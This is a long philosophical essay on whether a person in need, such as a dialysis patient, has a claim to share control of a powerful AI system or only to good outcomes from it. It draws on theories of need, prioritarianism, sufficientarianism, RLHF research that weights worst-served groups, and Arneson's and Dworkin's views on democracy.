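# Need and the control of AI: a claim to a share of power or only to good outcomes

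## Two things a person in need might claim from AI

Many theories of justice give priority to helping people who are badly off. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and sufficientarians think what matters most is that everyone has enough. Philosophers developed these views mainly for goods such as income, food and medical care. A powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system can supply such goods, but somebody also has to direct it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a small number of decision-makers currently make many of the important design choices. A person in need might therefore ask that the system serve her well, or ask for a part in directing it. A theory that supports the first request may not support the second.

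Suppose one powerful AI system serves three people: its builder, who is well off; a teacher of middling means; and a patient with failing kidneys who can't afford dialysis, the regular filtering of the blood that would keep her alive. The system can run clinics, allocate medicines and housing, and do most of the work for which people now earn wages. The patient contributed no money, labour or data to it. What does she have a right to ask for?

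Few real people have contributed so little to AI. In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that the public has a claim to govern AI partly because society as a whole produces the data AI depends on. The patient cannot use this argument, so any claim she has comes from her condition.

### Need, want, stake and desert

A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, while a want is something she would merely like to have. This distinction owes most to the philosopher David Wiggins, and the encyclopedia entry *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes the dispute behind it. If someone says that Mary needs a hat, it is reasonable to ask what for, and the answer may be that she burns in the sun, but nobody asks what a baby needs a clean diaper for. Brian Barry held that every claim of need has an unspoken "in order to", and that only the end it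 serves matters morally. Wiggins replied that "need" in its weightier sense already means needed in order to avoid harm. The needs he thought morally important, which he called vital, are those where going without is gravely bad, the person cannot adapt to the lack, and hardly anything else would do. Dialysis clearly qualifies, since only a transplant could replace it.

Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, restates Wiggins's account in terms of possible futures. A person needs a thing if, for some later moment, she has it in every realistic future in which she is unharmed at that moment, and there is at least one such future. Colton gives two counterexamples. Someone stranded in the desert at sunset in a T-shirt would say he needs a fire, warm clothes and a vehicle, but each of these appears in only some of the futures in which he survives, so by Wiggins's test he needs none of them. Similarly,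 anyone near a bomb with a 70 per cent chance of going off needs to stay away from it, although in some futures he walks up to it unharmed. On Colton's alternative, a person needs a thing if her life, or its expected quality, would go worse in a particular way without it than with it.

The choice between these tests matters when the thing in question is a vote. On the strict test, the patient does not need a vote if there is even one realistic future in which a kind builder keeps her alive without it. On Colton's test, she needs a vote if her prospects are worse without one. Whether they are worse is a hard factual question, which Colton's test at least leaves open. Colton's test also fits how people think about safety. People think passengers need seat belts, for example, even though most car journeys end well.

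Ordinary people seem to separate needs from wants. Miller, in *Needs-Based Justice*, describes an experiment by Yaari and Bar-Hillel in which respondents divided a shipment of grapefruit and avocados between two recipients. When the experimenters described how much vitamin each recipient could draw from the fruit, respondents overwhelmingly chose the division that gave both the same amount. When the same figures stood for pleasure, the most popular division maximized the total and left one recipient with twice the pleasure of the other.

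Need also differs from a stake, which is how much better or worse a person fares under one option than under another. A cap on the system's profits might cost the builder a fortune, so she has a large stake in that decision, but she does not need the fortune. The patient is in need but has no stake in a decision that leaves her health and income unchanged. The neediest are also not always the worst-off, meaning those whose lives go worst overall. In *Needing and Necessity*, Fletcher imagines Felipe, who is flourishing when he contracts a non-fatal illness that would bring long periods of pain and cut short many of his projects. Felipe is right that he needs a transplant, even though he would stay above any plausible minimum without one. For simplicity, the patient in the three-person case is both the neediest and the worst-off.

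Miller points out that people can reward desert in almost any form, with gold stars as well as money, provided the reward matches the performance, whereas only the thing a person lacks will satisfy her need. A seat on a governing board could therefore honour the builder's achievement, but it could meet the patient's need only if a say is one of the things she needs, or if the seat would get her the dialysis.

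### Does need carry moral weight of its own?

Fletcher doubts that need is as basic as some of its defenders suppose. He treats "needs" as a relative of "must", since both words express what holds in every possibility that meets some standard. "Hillary needs water" and "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" have the same structure, but the standard is her welfare in the first and victory under the election rules in the second. If the standard behind the weighty claims is the avoidance of harm, then their moral force comes from harm rather than from need itself. Soran Reader and Gillian Brock disagree. They hold that need is a fundamental moral idea that no other can replace, and that "because she needed it" can fully justify an act of help.

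Fletcher seems right that defining need in terms of harm fits poorly with the claim that need is morally fundamental. This matters less to the patient's case than it might seem, because both camps can agree that her condition gives other people a reason to get her dialysis, and neither view yet implies anything about whether she should have a vote. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick disagree more deeply. They hold that helping people in need may be generous, but that it is not a matter of justice unless someone has violated their rights. If Nozick is right, the patient has no claim of justice on the builder, and the dispute about control does not arise. His view conflicts with the common conviction that anyone who can save a stranger's life with little sacrifice must do so.

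### Outcome claims and control claims

An outcome claim is a claim that one's needs be met, whoever makes the decisions. A control claim is a claim to take part in deciding what an AI system does. Legal theorists have had terms for this difference for a century. In the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's scheme, which the encyclopedia entry *Rights* (2005) explains, a person has a claim when someone else owes her a duty, as an employer owes an employee wages. She has a power when she can change what she or others have a duty to do. A ship's captain uses a power when she orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, as does an admiral when he relieves her of command. The patient's outcome claim is a claim in Hohfeld's sense, while her control claim is a demand for powers.

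The two claims overlap a little, since people can often waive a claim they hold. The patient may refuse dialysis, which gives her some control over her own treatment but none over the system that offers it.

Bachmann and colleagues provide a formula that makes the difference sharper. They write an AI system as a function

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y,

where X is the input, P₁ to Pₙ are the preferences that n people have stated, and Y is the result. Let X be the patient's arrival at a clinic. If f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = f(X), the system ignores everyone's preferences, and Y may still be excellent dialysis. Her outcome claim is then satisfied and she has no control whatever. The reverse inference fails, though. A system may use what people tell it as information for pursuing an aim that somebody else chose. A clinic that adjusts the dose after asking where it hurts has responded to the patient, but she has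 decided nothing about how it runs. It is also telling that the model leaves the developer out of the list of n people, on the ground that the developer decides what f is.

For the same reason, Bachmann and colleagues distinguish control from alignment, the work of making a system act on human values. Control also concerns who takes part, at which stage, in which decisions and with what effect. They see opportunities for control throughout development, in decisions about whether to build a system for a given purpose, which data to use, what to train it towards, which values to instil, whether to deploy it, and how it behaves once it is running. The patient could share in these decisions in several ways.

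| Form of control | What the patient could do |
|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Help to fix what the system is to bring about, including how much each person's wellbeing counts |
| Voting | Cast a ballot on particular decisions, such as whether to deploy the system in clinics |
| Veto | Block a decision, without being able to choose what replaces it |
| Instructing one's own copy | Give orders to a copy of the system that works for her, within limits that others may set |
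| Appeal | Force a review that can overturn a decision about her |
| Dismissal | Help to remove the people in charge |

Appeal is the most modest of these. Mushkani and colleagues contrast the right to contest an AI system's decisions, which mostly lets individuals correct particular outputs, with the "power right" they favour, which would let communities shape the system's objectives and the risks it may run. Still, an appeal that can reverse a decision gives the patient some authority over it, whereas a survey gives none. Mushkani and colleagues adapt a ladder from Sherry Arnstein's work on citizen participation, and they place people who use AI services and occasionally fill in a feedback form on its lowest tier, as consumers. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) similarly grades the transfer of power, from informing a decision, to specifying the options, to making the decision, to governing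 the process for making decisions.

### Why a service or an income is not control

Public talk of "democratising AI" conflates these two claims. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues distinguish four meanings of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, a wider spread of its profits, and shared governance, which means influence over how people use, develop and distribute AI. They argue that the first three are about access.

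A patient who gets dialysis from a clinic run by an AI system has the use of that system, and if she also receives a basic income from the builder's profits, she has a share of the proceeds. Seger and colleagues describe one such profit-sharing scheme, the Windfall Clause, under which AI firms would commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits, such as those above one per cent of the world's economic output. Someone could live comfortably on these donations for decades without having any influence over what the firms' systems do.

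Companies have promised both things. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that promises outcomes, saying that "everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI" but that the company need not share the science. Seger and colleagues quote a later passage in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he wanted three distinct things to be widely shared: the benefits of advanced AI, access to it and its governance.

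Control and access can conflict. If the public prefers to restrict some dangerous kind of system, shared governance reduces its use. The patient could have a vote and still lose a service because of how others voted.

Ownership usually combines control with income, which may be why people confuse them. *Participatory AI* (2025) calls for community ownership of AI tools, by which it means both decision rights and a claim on the value that community data produces. The philosopher John Christman has argued for separating ownership into control rights, such as the right to use, manage or modify a thing, and rights to the income from it. Weithman (1995), reviewing Christman's *Distributive Justice and the Complex Structure of Ownership*, replies that the two kinds overlap, because the right to run a business on one's land looks like both. They overlap with AI too, since if the patient could instruct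 her own copy of the system, she might put it to work and live on the earnings. Still, control and income are clearly separate in some cases. In a trust, the trustee controls the money but may not spend it on herself, while the beneficiary receives it without controlling it.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* goes further and calls democratic control of large AI systems illusory, because building and running them takes immense effort. It compares them to nuclear power, where a central operator keeps control. The comparison doesn't fully support this claim, since voters can elect a government that closes a reactor even though few people could run one. The effort a large AI system requires is a good reason to doubt that the patient will ever own one, but a weaker reason to doubt that she could vote on its objective.

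### Four answers

If each person's share of control matched her contribution, the patient would get no share, because she contributed nothing. Her need would not affect her share, however severe it became.

People who think that her need does count can give four answers to the question of what it entitles her to.

- Need grounds only an outcome claim. The builder, or whoever directs the system, must see that the patient gets dialysis, and has no further duty to share decisions with her.
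- Need grounds control because control secures outcomes. Those in charge may forget the patient, misjudge what she requires or stop caring, and a vote or a veto protects her against that.
- Need grounds control because a say is itself something people need. Without one the patient lives under another person's unchecked power, even if that person is kind.
- Need grounds a larger than equal share. Because more of her life depends on the system, or because she has less power to begin with, her vote should count for more than the builder's.

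Existing theories of need give the third answer some support, though less than it may appear. David Braybrooke counts as basic whatever people must have to fill four social roles, one of which is citizen. If an AI system takes over much of what citizens used to decide, a say in the system could plausibly count as basic too. Len Doyal and Ian Gough recognize only two basic needs, physical health and autonomy. But by autonomy they mean the mental competence to deliberate and choose, which the patient can have without a vote.

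Under the fourth answer, the extra share is hard to measure. With claims to goods, the need often determines the size of the claim. A woman who needs 2,000 kilocalories a day and has 1,500 has a claim to 500 more. Nothing similar determines how many extra votes a person with failing kidneys should have. Bachmann and colleagues allow that people whom a system affects more may deserve more consideration, and they suggest setting the weights democratically as well, but that leaves open how much each person's vote should count in that decision.

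Two changes to the case show how a claim to control differs from a claim to good outcomes. Suppose first that the builder could guarantee the patient's dialysis for life. She would then not need a vote to secure it, but the argument that people need a say for its own sake would still apply. Now suppose there is no guarantee, each of the three has one vote, and the builder and the teacher always vote together against paying for the clinic. The patient has an equal share of control but still no dialysis. Anyone who wanted her to have control because it would keep her alive has to give her something stronger, such as a veto or extra votes, or go back to asking for the dialysis itself.

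## What priority for the worst-off does and does not settle

If two neighbours can outvote a patient who needs dialysis, she may look for help in theories of justice that put the worst-off first. Prioritarianism and sufficientarianism both do this, in different ways, and both are stated precisely enough to work out what each implies about the builder's AI system.

### How each theory ranks outcomes

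Derek Parfit made prioritarianism prominent with a lecture in 1991, and Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug give the view a formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025). Suppose an outcome gives N people lifetime wellbeing of w₁, w₂ and so on up to w_N. Utilitarians judge the outcome by the plain sum of these numbers. Prioritarians judge it by

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N),

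where g is a function that always rises, but more and more slowly (in mathematical terms, it is strictly increasing and strictly concave). The square root is one such function. A rise in wellbeing from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score, while a rise from 99 to 100 adds only about 0.05.

In *Prioritarianism*, Arneson compares Dolores, who has been mentally ill since adolescence and often homeless, with Felicity, who owns around 100 yachts. Someone has a bowl of ice cream to give to one of them. It would add one unit of wellbeing to Dolores's lifetime total of 800, or three units to Felicity's 10,000. A utilitarian has to give it to Felicity, but Arneson thinks it should go to Dolores. Scoring each lifetime total by its square root also favours Dolores, but only just, since her one unit adds about 0.018 to the score and Felicity's three add 0.015. If Felicity stood to gain four units, the same formula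 would favour her.

Much of the theory therefore depends on how sharply g bends, and prioritarians disagree about that. Parfit's lecture used a case from Thomas Nagel, in which a family can move to a city, where a sick child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit put the sick child's wellbeing at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb, and the healthy child's at 20 and 25. People who favour the city often cite the sick child's greater need. But if g is the square root, the suburb scores higher, by 8 to about 7.6, and it also scores higher with the logarithm, which bends more sharply. The city comes out ahead only if g bends more sharply still, as with g(w) = −1/w.

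Prioritarians care about how badly off a person is, not how far she is behind others. Parfit compared this to breathing at high altitude, which would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down. The patient's claim to dialysis is equally strong whether the people around her are rich or poor.

Sufficientarians start from a threshold. In *Enough is too much*, Knight (2021) reads Harry Frankfurt's early version of the view as holding that providing enough is the only goal of distribution, and contrasts it with a more moderate view that most sufficientarians now hold. The moderate view gives absolute priority to bringing people up to the threshold, or as close as possible, but still counts other goals once that is done. Roger Crisp, who defends a view of this kind, places the threshold at the level below which a person warrants compassion.

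Adler and Holtug turn Crisp's view into a two-step ranking. The first step caps each person's wellbeing at the threshold, applies g and adds up the results. If two outcomes tie, the second step compares them by total wellbeing above the threshold. The ranking therefore agrees with prioritarianism when everyone affected is below the threshold and with utilitarianism when everyone affected is above it.

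Under absolute priority, if the patient were below the threshold and everyone else above it, the slightest relief for her would outweigh any benefit to any number of other people. Knight objects to this and suggests that having enough should be one weighty goal among several. Shields (2017) also departs from the older view, by rejecting the thesis that distribution stops mattering once everyone has enough. He holds that the character of our reasons to benefit a person changes at the threshold, so that their weight begins to fall at a different rate. This view is more plausible than absolute priority, but we cannot use it to rank the builder's options until someone specifies how large the change is.

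### The three-person case in numbers

Suppose the builder's lifetime wellbeing is 100, the teacher's is 36 and the patient's is 4. The AI system can choose one of two options. Option Y pays for dialysis and raises the patient to 25. Option Z spends the same resources on things the other two want, which raises the builder to 121 and the teacher to 49.

| | Now | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|
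| Builder | 100 | 100 | 121 |
| Teacher | 36 | 36 | 49 |
| Patient | 4 | 25 | 4 |
| Plain sum | 140 | 161 | 174 |
| Sum of square roots | 18 | 21 | 20 |
| Votes, if each prefers what benefits her | – | 1 | 2 |

The plain sum favours Z, which adds 34 units against 21 for Y. With the square root as g, the prioritarian favours Y, which adds 3 to the score against 2 for Z. Crisp's ranking, if it also uses the square root, favours Y wherever the threshold is above 4. Frankfurt's doctrine can favour Z. If having enough means having 40, Z gives the teacher enough, while Y leaves both the teacher and the patient below 40. Anyone who only counts the people with enough must then choose Z, although it does nothing for the person furthest below the threshold. Critics call this the inverted priority objection, and it is one reason most sufficientarians moved to the moderate view.

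Suppose the builder has instructed the system to maximise the sum of square roots, and nobody else can change the instruction. A small gain for the patient counts about three times as much as the same gain for the teacher, and five times as much as for the builder. The system chooses Y and the patient gets her dialysis, but she has no control over the system even though its objective gives her the most weight.

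If the three vote instead, each has an equal share of control, Z wins two to one, and the patient gets nothing. Z also has the larger plain sum, but that is a coincidence. If Z had offered the builder and the teacher only one unit each, it would still have won two to one, even though the patient stood to gain 21 units and the other two only 2 between them. Some theorists would correct this by giving more votes to people with more at stake, but prioritarianism does not require that, because it weights benefits rather than votes.

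Someone also has to choose the function g. A milder prioritarian might raise wellbeing to the power of three-quarters instead of taking its square root. Option Z then scores higher, by about 8.7 to 8.4, and the patient goes without dialysis even though the formula still gives priority to the worse off. So whoever chooses g has power over her, and can use it while sincerely accepting the theory.

The same is true of whoever sets a sufficientarian threshold. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, complain that remarkably little has been written about how to select it. They prove that a group can do so by voting. If the number of voters is odd, and each voter likes a threshold less the further it lies from her favourite, simple majority rule respects unanimous opinion and gives nobody a reason to misstate her view. With three voters and a single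 scale of wellbeing, the middle proposal wins, so the patient's proposal would lose if she wanted the highest threshold.

Giving priority to the worst-off can conflict with what a badly off person would choose for herself. Adler and Holtug discuss an objection by Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, in which Anandi has an equal chance of developing a severe or a slight impairment and must have treatment before she knows which. One treatment would leave her wellbeing at 4 if the impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. The other would leave it at 2 if severe and 10 if slight. The second gives her higher expected wellbeing, 6 against 5.5, so she has good reason to choose it. But a prioritarian who averages the square roots of the results gets 2.32 for the first treatment and 2.29 for the second, and so would overrule her and choose the first.

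Some prioritarians answer this by applying g to a person's expected wellbeing, which restores Anandi's choice. Others use the theory only to settle conflicts between different people. Both replies seem reasonable, but an AI system would need one of them built in, and prioritarians have not agreed on which.

### Weight for the worst-served group in AI training

Researchers have written similar priorities into the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. A reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If everyone's comparisons go into a single reward model, a small group with unusual preferences has little effect on it.

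Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how little. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with opposed tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the choices of the eventual minority correctly 70 per cent of the time. When the other group was ten times larger, this fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. Their remedy was to sort users into groups by their choices and train a reward model for each. They then looked for the language model π that maximises

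min over groups u of F_u(π),

where F_u(π) is group u's average reward from the model's answers, less a penalty for straying far from the original model. In practice, each round of training improves the model for whichever group it currently serves worst. This is a more extreme priority than the square root gives, since no gain to a better-served group can make up for a loss to the worst-served one.

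The method helped in the paper's tests. On one set of preferences, GPT-4 as judge favoured the new model over the original in 57.5 per cent of comparisons by one group's standards and 60 per cent by the other's. A model trained with a single reward on data split ten to one between the groups won 55 per cent by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. These comparisons used only 50 prompts, and no real minority took part.

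Later work has found limits to the method. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an experiment in which most users wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The method served the minority badly when it supplied less than about 20 per cent of the data, because there was too little evidence to learn its preferences. Their alternative uses everyone's data to learn which features of an answer people care about, and each group's own data to learn how much that group cares about each feature. This raised win rates by up to 20 per cent. The result suggests that giving a group a high weight does little for it if the system has misjudged its preferences.

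Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, give worse-served groups more weight without ignoring the others. They keep a running score h, between 0 and 1, of how well the model has matched each group's opinions, and set the group's weight in proportion to exp((1 − h)/0.1). A group with a score of 0.6 gets about seven times the weight of a group with 0.8. In tests on survey questions, where the groups were countries and American demographic groups, this improved the result for the worst-served group by up to 28 per cent compared with plain averaging. In most tests it also gave better overall results than considering only the worst-served group.

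Weights can also guide which people developers consult. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) combines extra weight for chosen groups with a setting for how much fairness matters. In one class of cases, a strong enough fairness setting leads to the allocation that is best for the worst-served group, whatever extra weights the designers chose.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, instead try to serve every group well at once. Their system uses what it knows about users to give different groups different answers. They measure success by distortion, which is the wellbeing a group would get from the best single mix of answers, divided by the wellbeing it actually gets. Using people's ratings of four coffees, they reduced the worst-served group's distortion to 1.08, from 1.28 under a method that ignored groups. That group therefore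 got roughly 93 per cent of the wellbeing it would get from the best single mix, up from 78 per cent.

Their guarantee has a limit that also applies to ballots. A comparison shows which of two answers a person prefers, but may not show by how much. Let β measure how reliably people pick the answer that is better for them. Even with unlimited data, the best guarantee that holds for every possible population is a distortion of

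(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

which is about 1.3 when β is 2 and about 5 when β is 10. The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more consistently, because someone who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about whether it is slightly better or vastly better. An occasional mistake is informative, since people make more mistakes when the difference is small.

None of this research gives priority to the worst-off in the philosophers' sense. It puts first the group whose preferences the model's answers satisfy least, which could include a very rich person with unusual taste in film reviews. The group's members also have no control over the system, because researchers choose the objective and, in several of these studies, other software stands in for the people whose preferences count. A language model can also give two users different answers at little extra cost, but the builder's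 system cannot spend the same money on both dialysis and Option Z.

### Choosing a principle from behind a veil

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would choose priority for the worst-off if they had the power to decide. They borrowed the veil of ignorance from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. In the main game, a participant gathered wood alongside three computer players. Some players had fields thick with trees and others had sparse ones. The participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant to follow. It could maximise the group's total harvest, mostly by working in the dense fields, or help the disadvantaged players first.

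Some participants chose behind the veil, before they knew which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards. Across five studies with 2,508 participants, those behind the veil were consistently more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to stand by it later, when they knew their position and could gain by switching. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the difference.

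That last finding bears on a philosophical dispute about the veil. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone would maximise average wellbeing. In the three-person case, she would choose Z, which averages 58, over Y, which averages about 54. Lara Buchak replies that a person behind the veil can reasonably give extra weight to the worst positions. If the lowest position counts three times and the middle one twice, Y totals 247 and Z totals 231. Participants in these experiments mostly reasoned in neither way, and seem to have asked what was fair.

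The studies are good evidence that many people would accept a worst-off objective for an AI assistant, at least when only a few trees are at stake. They offer less support for giving the patient a vote. Behind the veil of ignorance, people don't know which position they hold, so nobody can speak as the patient, and one impartial person could choose for all three.

### Claims to a share of the benefits

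Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, builds on Rawls more directly. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that principles of justice apply to AI because it now helps to run the institutions that shape people's lives. Algorithms already influence who gets bail, a loan or public housing. Rawls held that inequalities in such institutions must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, and Gabriel concludes that AI systems in these roles must meet the same standard. An unbiased welfare algorithm would still fall short of it if another design would leave the poorest better off.

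Priority for the worst-off is mostly a demand for good outcomes. Gabriel adds that people subject to AI systems should be able to understand and accept the reasons for using them, so a purely private goal such as the builder's profit could not justify the system that allocates dialysis. The patient would then be entitled to a justification as well as good treatment, but she could receive both without having any part in the decision. Rawls's separate requirement of equal political liberties comes closer to a claim to control, though Gabriel uses the basic liberties mainly to argue against discrimination and surveillance.

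In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (July 2026), Gabriel and Kasirzadeh claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who contributed nothing to them. They distinguish this entitlement from a right to a say in how the technology is governed, which they think is probably also justified.

In the early 1600s, the Chamberlen family of London developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959, Nils Bohlin designed the modern seat belt for Volvo, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Passengers worldwide benefited without having any authority over Volvo.

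Of their five arguments, the one from human rights applies especially well to the patient. When a technology is the only way to prevent a grave harm, they argue, the duty to provide it can override its owner's right to exclusive control. This would limit what the builder may do with her system without transferring any of her power to the patient. They concede that the argument weakens as people's needs are met and may no longer apply once those needs are met. They intend the other four arguments, which appeal to beneficence, luck of birth, shared knowledge and global economic justice, to extend the claim further.

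Universal benefit is a weaker standard than priority for the worst-off, and a trial in Sierra Leone illustrates the difference. In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised pupils' mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. Sierra Leone is one of the world's poorest countries, so this was a substantial benefit to a disadvantaged population, but the stronger students within that population gained most.

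A prioritarian would still prefer this result to no tutor, provided that nobody was worse off for it. She might also rank a gain for a strong student in Sierra Leone above an equal gain for a weak student in a rich country, because test scores are a poor guide to how well someone's life is going. But she would want to know whether a version aimed at the weakest students could have helped them more, which we can't tell from an average of 0.26.

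### Priority in the distribution of what?

Adler and Holtug's version of prioritarianism is welfarist, meaning it ranks outcomes only by people's wellbeing. Its Pareto Indifference axiom holds that two outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. Suppose Y comes about in one case because the builder ordered it and in another because all three people agreed to it, and wellbeing is 100, 36 and 25 in both. Welfarists must say that the two outcomes are equally good. They can value the patient's having a say if it makes her life go better, but then her wellbeing would be higher than 25 and the example would have changed.

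Rawls measured advantage by what he called social primary goods, the things citizens need whatever their plans in life, rather than by wellbeing. Gabriel mentions income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls's full list also contains basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, and the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility. If directing a powerful AI system is such a position, the builder has more of a primary good than the patient, even when the patient is in excellent health.

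Power fits awkwardly into the prioritarian formula, which is based only on each person's own level. The patient's share of control, unlike her health, depends on how much the others have. Giving each of the three people ten votes instead of one would leave her as powerful as before. Anyone who wants to extend priority or sufficiency to power has to explain what counts as having little power, or enough.

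Rawls's list does not guarantee the patient a share either. He required equal political liberties for everyone, but he allowed inequalities in the powers of office if the offices are open to all under fair conditions and the inequalities benefit the least advantaged more than any alternative would. If control of the AI system is like the right to vote, the patient should have as much of it as the builder. If it is more like running a hospital, the builder may keep control as long as she won the post fairly and no other arrangement would do more for the patient.

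## The view that control is only a means to welfare

Some philosophers, known as instrumentalists, think power should be distributed in whatever way leads to the best results. Surgery is a familiar example. Few people think patients should elect their surgeons, and patients care much more about how well a surgeon operates than about who appointed the surgeon. Instrumentalists would likewise give the patient in the three-person case some control over the builder's AI system only if that led to better results.

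### Arneson's argument

Richard Arneson, who invented the case of Dolores and Felicity, has long defended this view of government. In *Debate: Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy* (2003), he argues that a democratic government, when it is legitimate, is so because over time it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), quote his view that to have a right to power is to be entitled "to serve as steward for interests of the affected parties". A steward is someone who holds power over others in order to serve their interests.

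Arneson wrote about governments, but his reasoning carries over to AI in four steps.

1. Whoever controls a powerful AI system has power over other people.
2. Only its results for the people it affects can justify power over others.
3. A person in need has a claim to a result, namely that she avoids serious harm.
4. So need gives her no claim to control the system, except where her having control would improve the results.

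Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, illustrates the second step with a story about five strangers in danger high on a mountain, on a slope so steep that they must rope themselves together. Three are experienced climbers who have led people to safety before, and two are novices. The novices propose that all five vote on the route, since the choice affects them all equally. Arneson thinks the three climbers should decide and may force the others to accept this. In his view, nobody has a right to take part in a decision if her participation makes it worse and others suffer serious harm as a result. He gives the same answer if the worst danger is broken bones or a night of extreme cold, and even if the descent lasts a lifetime.

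The story is persuasive partly because the climbers are on the same rope, so if they choose badly, they fall too. The builder doesn't share the patient's risk, since she will be well off whatever the system does about dialysis. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that better-informed people might have more power when everyone has the same interests, but they reject this when interests diverge, because expertise doesn't make anyone more inclined to look after other people.

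Another of Arneson's examples is closer to the patient's position. A boat full of refugees sinks near a beach, and only a few sunbathers have the lifeguard training to organise a rescue. Arneson argues that the other sunbathers must obey them. The refugees' need could hardly be more urgent, but it justifies putting the lifeguards in charge without giving the refugees any authority.

This example also helps clarify whose results matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, Arneson argues that power over a person can be justified only by protecting that person's own interests or rights. Taken strictly, that would forbid the lifeguards' orders, because the sunbathers obey for the sake of the refugees. The 2019 article instead requires the best consequences by an impartial standard. This wording fits the beach example better, but it protects the patient less. If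 the impartial standard were the plain sum of wellbeing, it would favour Option Z, which leaves her without dialysis. Arneson points out that instrumentalists can choose other standards, including the fulfilment of rights or how far people relate to one another as equals.

Arneson's reasoning also counts against the builder. He denies that experts have a right to rule, even if they are selfless and know every important political truth. Giving everyone the vote might encourage public spirit and solidarity, and so improve people's lives even if the laws were worse. If expertise gives nobody a right to rule, having built the system doesn't give the builder one. She may keep control only while no other feasible arrangement would produce better results.

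The exception in the fourth step can therefore be large. Suppose an instrumentalist scores outcomes by the sum of the square roots of wellbeing, as in the earlier table. The present situation scores 18, paying for dialysis (Option Y) scores 21, and Option Z scores 20. If the three people vote, Z wins. Suppose instead that the builder decides alone, choosing Y with probability p and otherwise changing nothing. The expected score is then 18 + 3p, which is better than the vote's 20 only if p is above two-thirds. If the patient alone decides and is sure to choose Y, the score is 21. On these figures, an instrumentalist should give the patient the whole decision for as long as she can be expected to use it well.

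Arneson himself supports democracy, on instrumental grounds, although he thinks this century may bring problems, such as climate change, that call for authoritarian solutions.

### Dworkin on results and the distribution of power

Ronald Dworkin reached a similar view by thinking about equality. He held that a political community must treat all its citizens with equal concern. Josse notes in *Dworkin and Political Equality* that one can read this as a demand on the outcomes of politics or on its procedures. In a 1987 essay, later a chapter of *Sovereign Virtue*, Dworkin contrasted two ways of judging a democracy. We can ask whether it tends to produce decisions that treat everyone with equal concern, or we can ignore the decisions and ask whether the process distributes power equally. He called the second approach detached and preferred the first.

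*Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage* (Li 2022) sets out Dworkin's reasons. Equal power could mean equal impact, the difference a person can make through her own vote, or equal influence, which also includes her ability to lead others to vote as she does. Equal impact is too weak a requirement, because it is met even when a rich person and a poor person have one vote each but the rich one sways thousands of others. Equal influence is too strong, because even in a society where everyone had a just share of resources, the government would have to stop people from spending their own share on politics while leaving others free to spend theirs on whatever they liked.

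The same difficulty would arise with the AI system. If the builder, the teacher and the patient each had one vote on its objective, they would have equal impact but not equal influence, because the builder understands the system best and has time to draft proposals, while the patient is often too ill to attend. Making their influence equal would probably mean silencing the builder. Dworkin seems right that nobody would want this, but the objection is weaker against equal votes, which are easy to provide.

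Dworkin also rejected the idea that political power is a resource. According to Ruiz (2002), he thought that politics in a just community is a matter of responsibility, which citizens exercise as moral agents. If so, the patient cannot demand a share of the builder's control of the system in the way she might demand a share of a large income.

Dworkin held that equality requires no further sharing of power once people have the resources justice requires, but the patient's society does not meet that condition. Where people lack those resources, Li notes, Dworkin recommended measures to give some citizens more leverage, so that influence comes closer to what it would be under a just distribution. A person who cannot afford dialysis has a good case for such leverage.

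Dworkin's main reason for giving every citizen an equal vote was that equal votes have come to symbolise equal standing. This reason would not apply in a society where people attached no such meaning to them. He pointed out that voters accept electoral districts of slightly different sizes without feeling insulted, and he thought it could even be fair to draw the districts so that votes in poorer areas counted for more.

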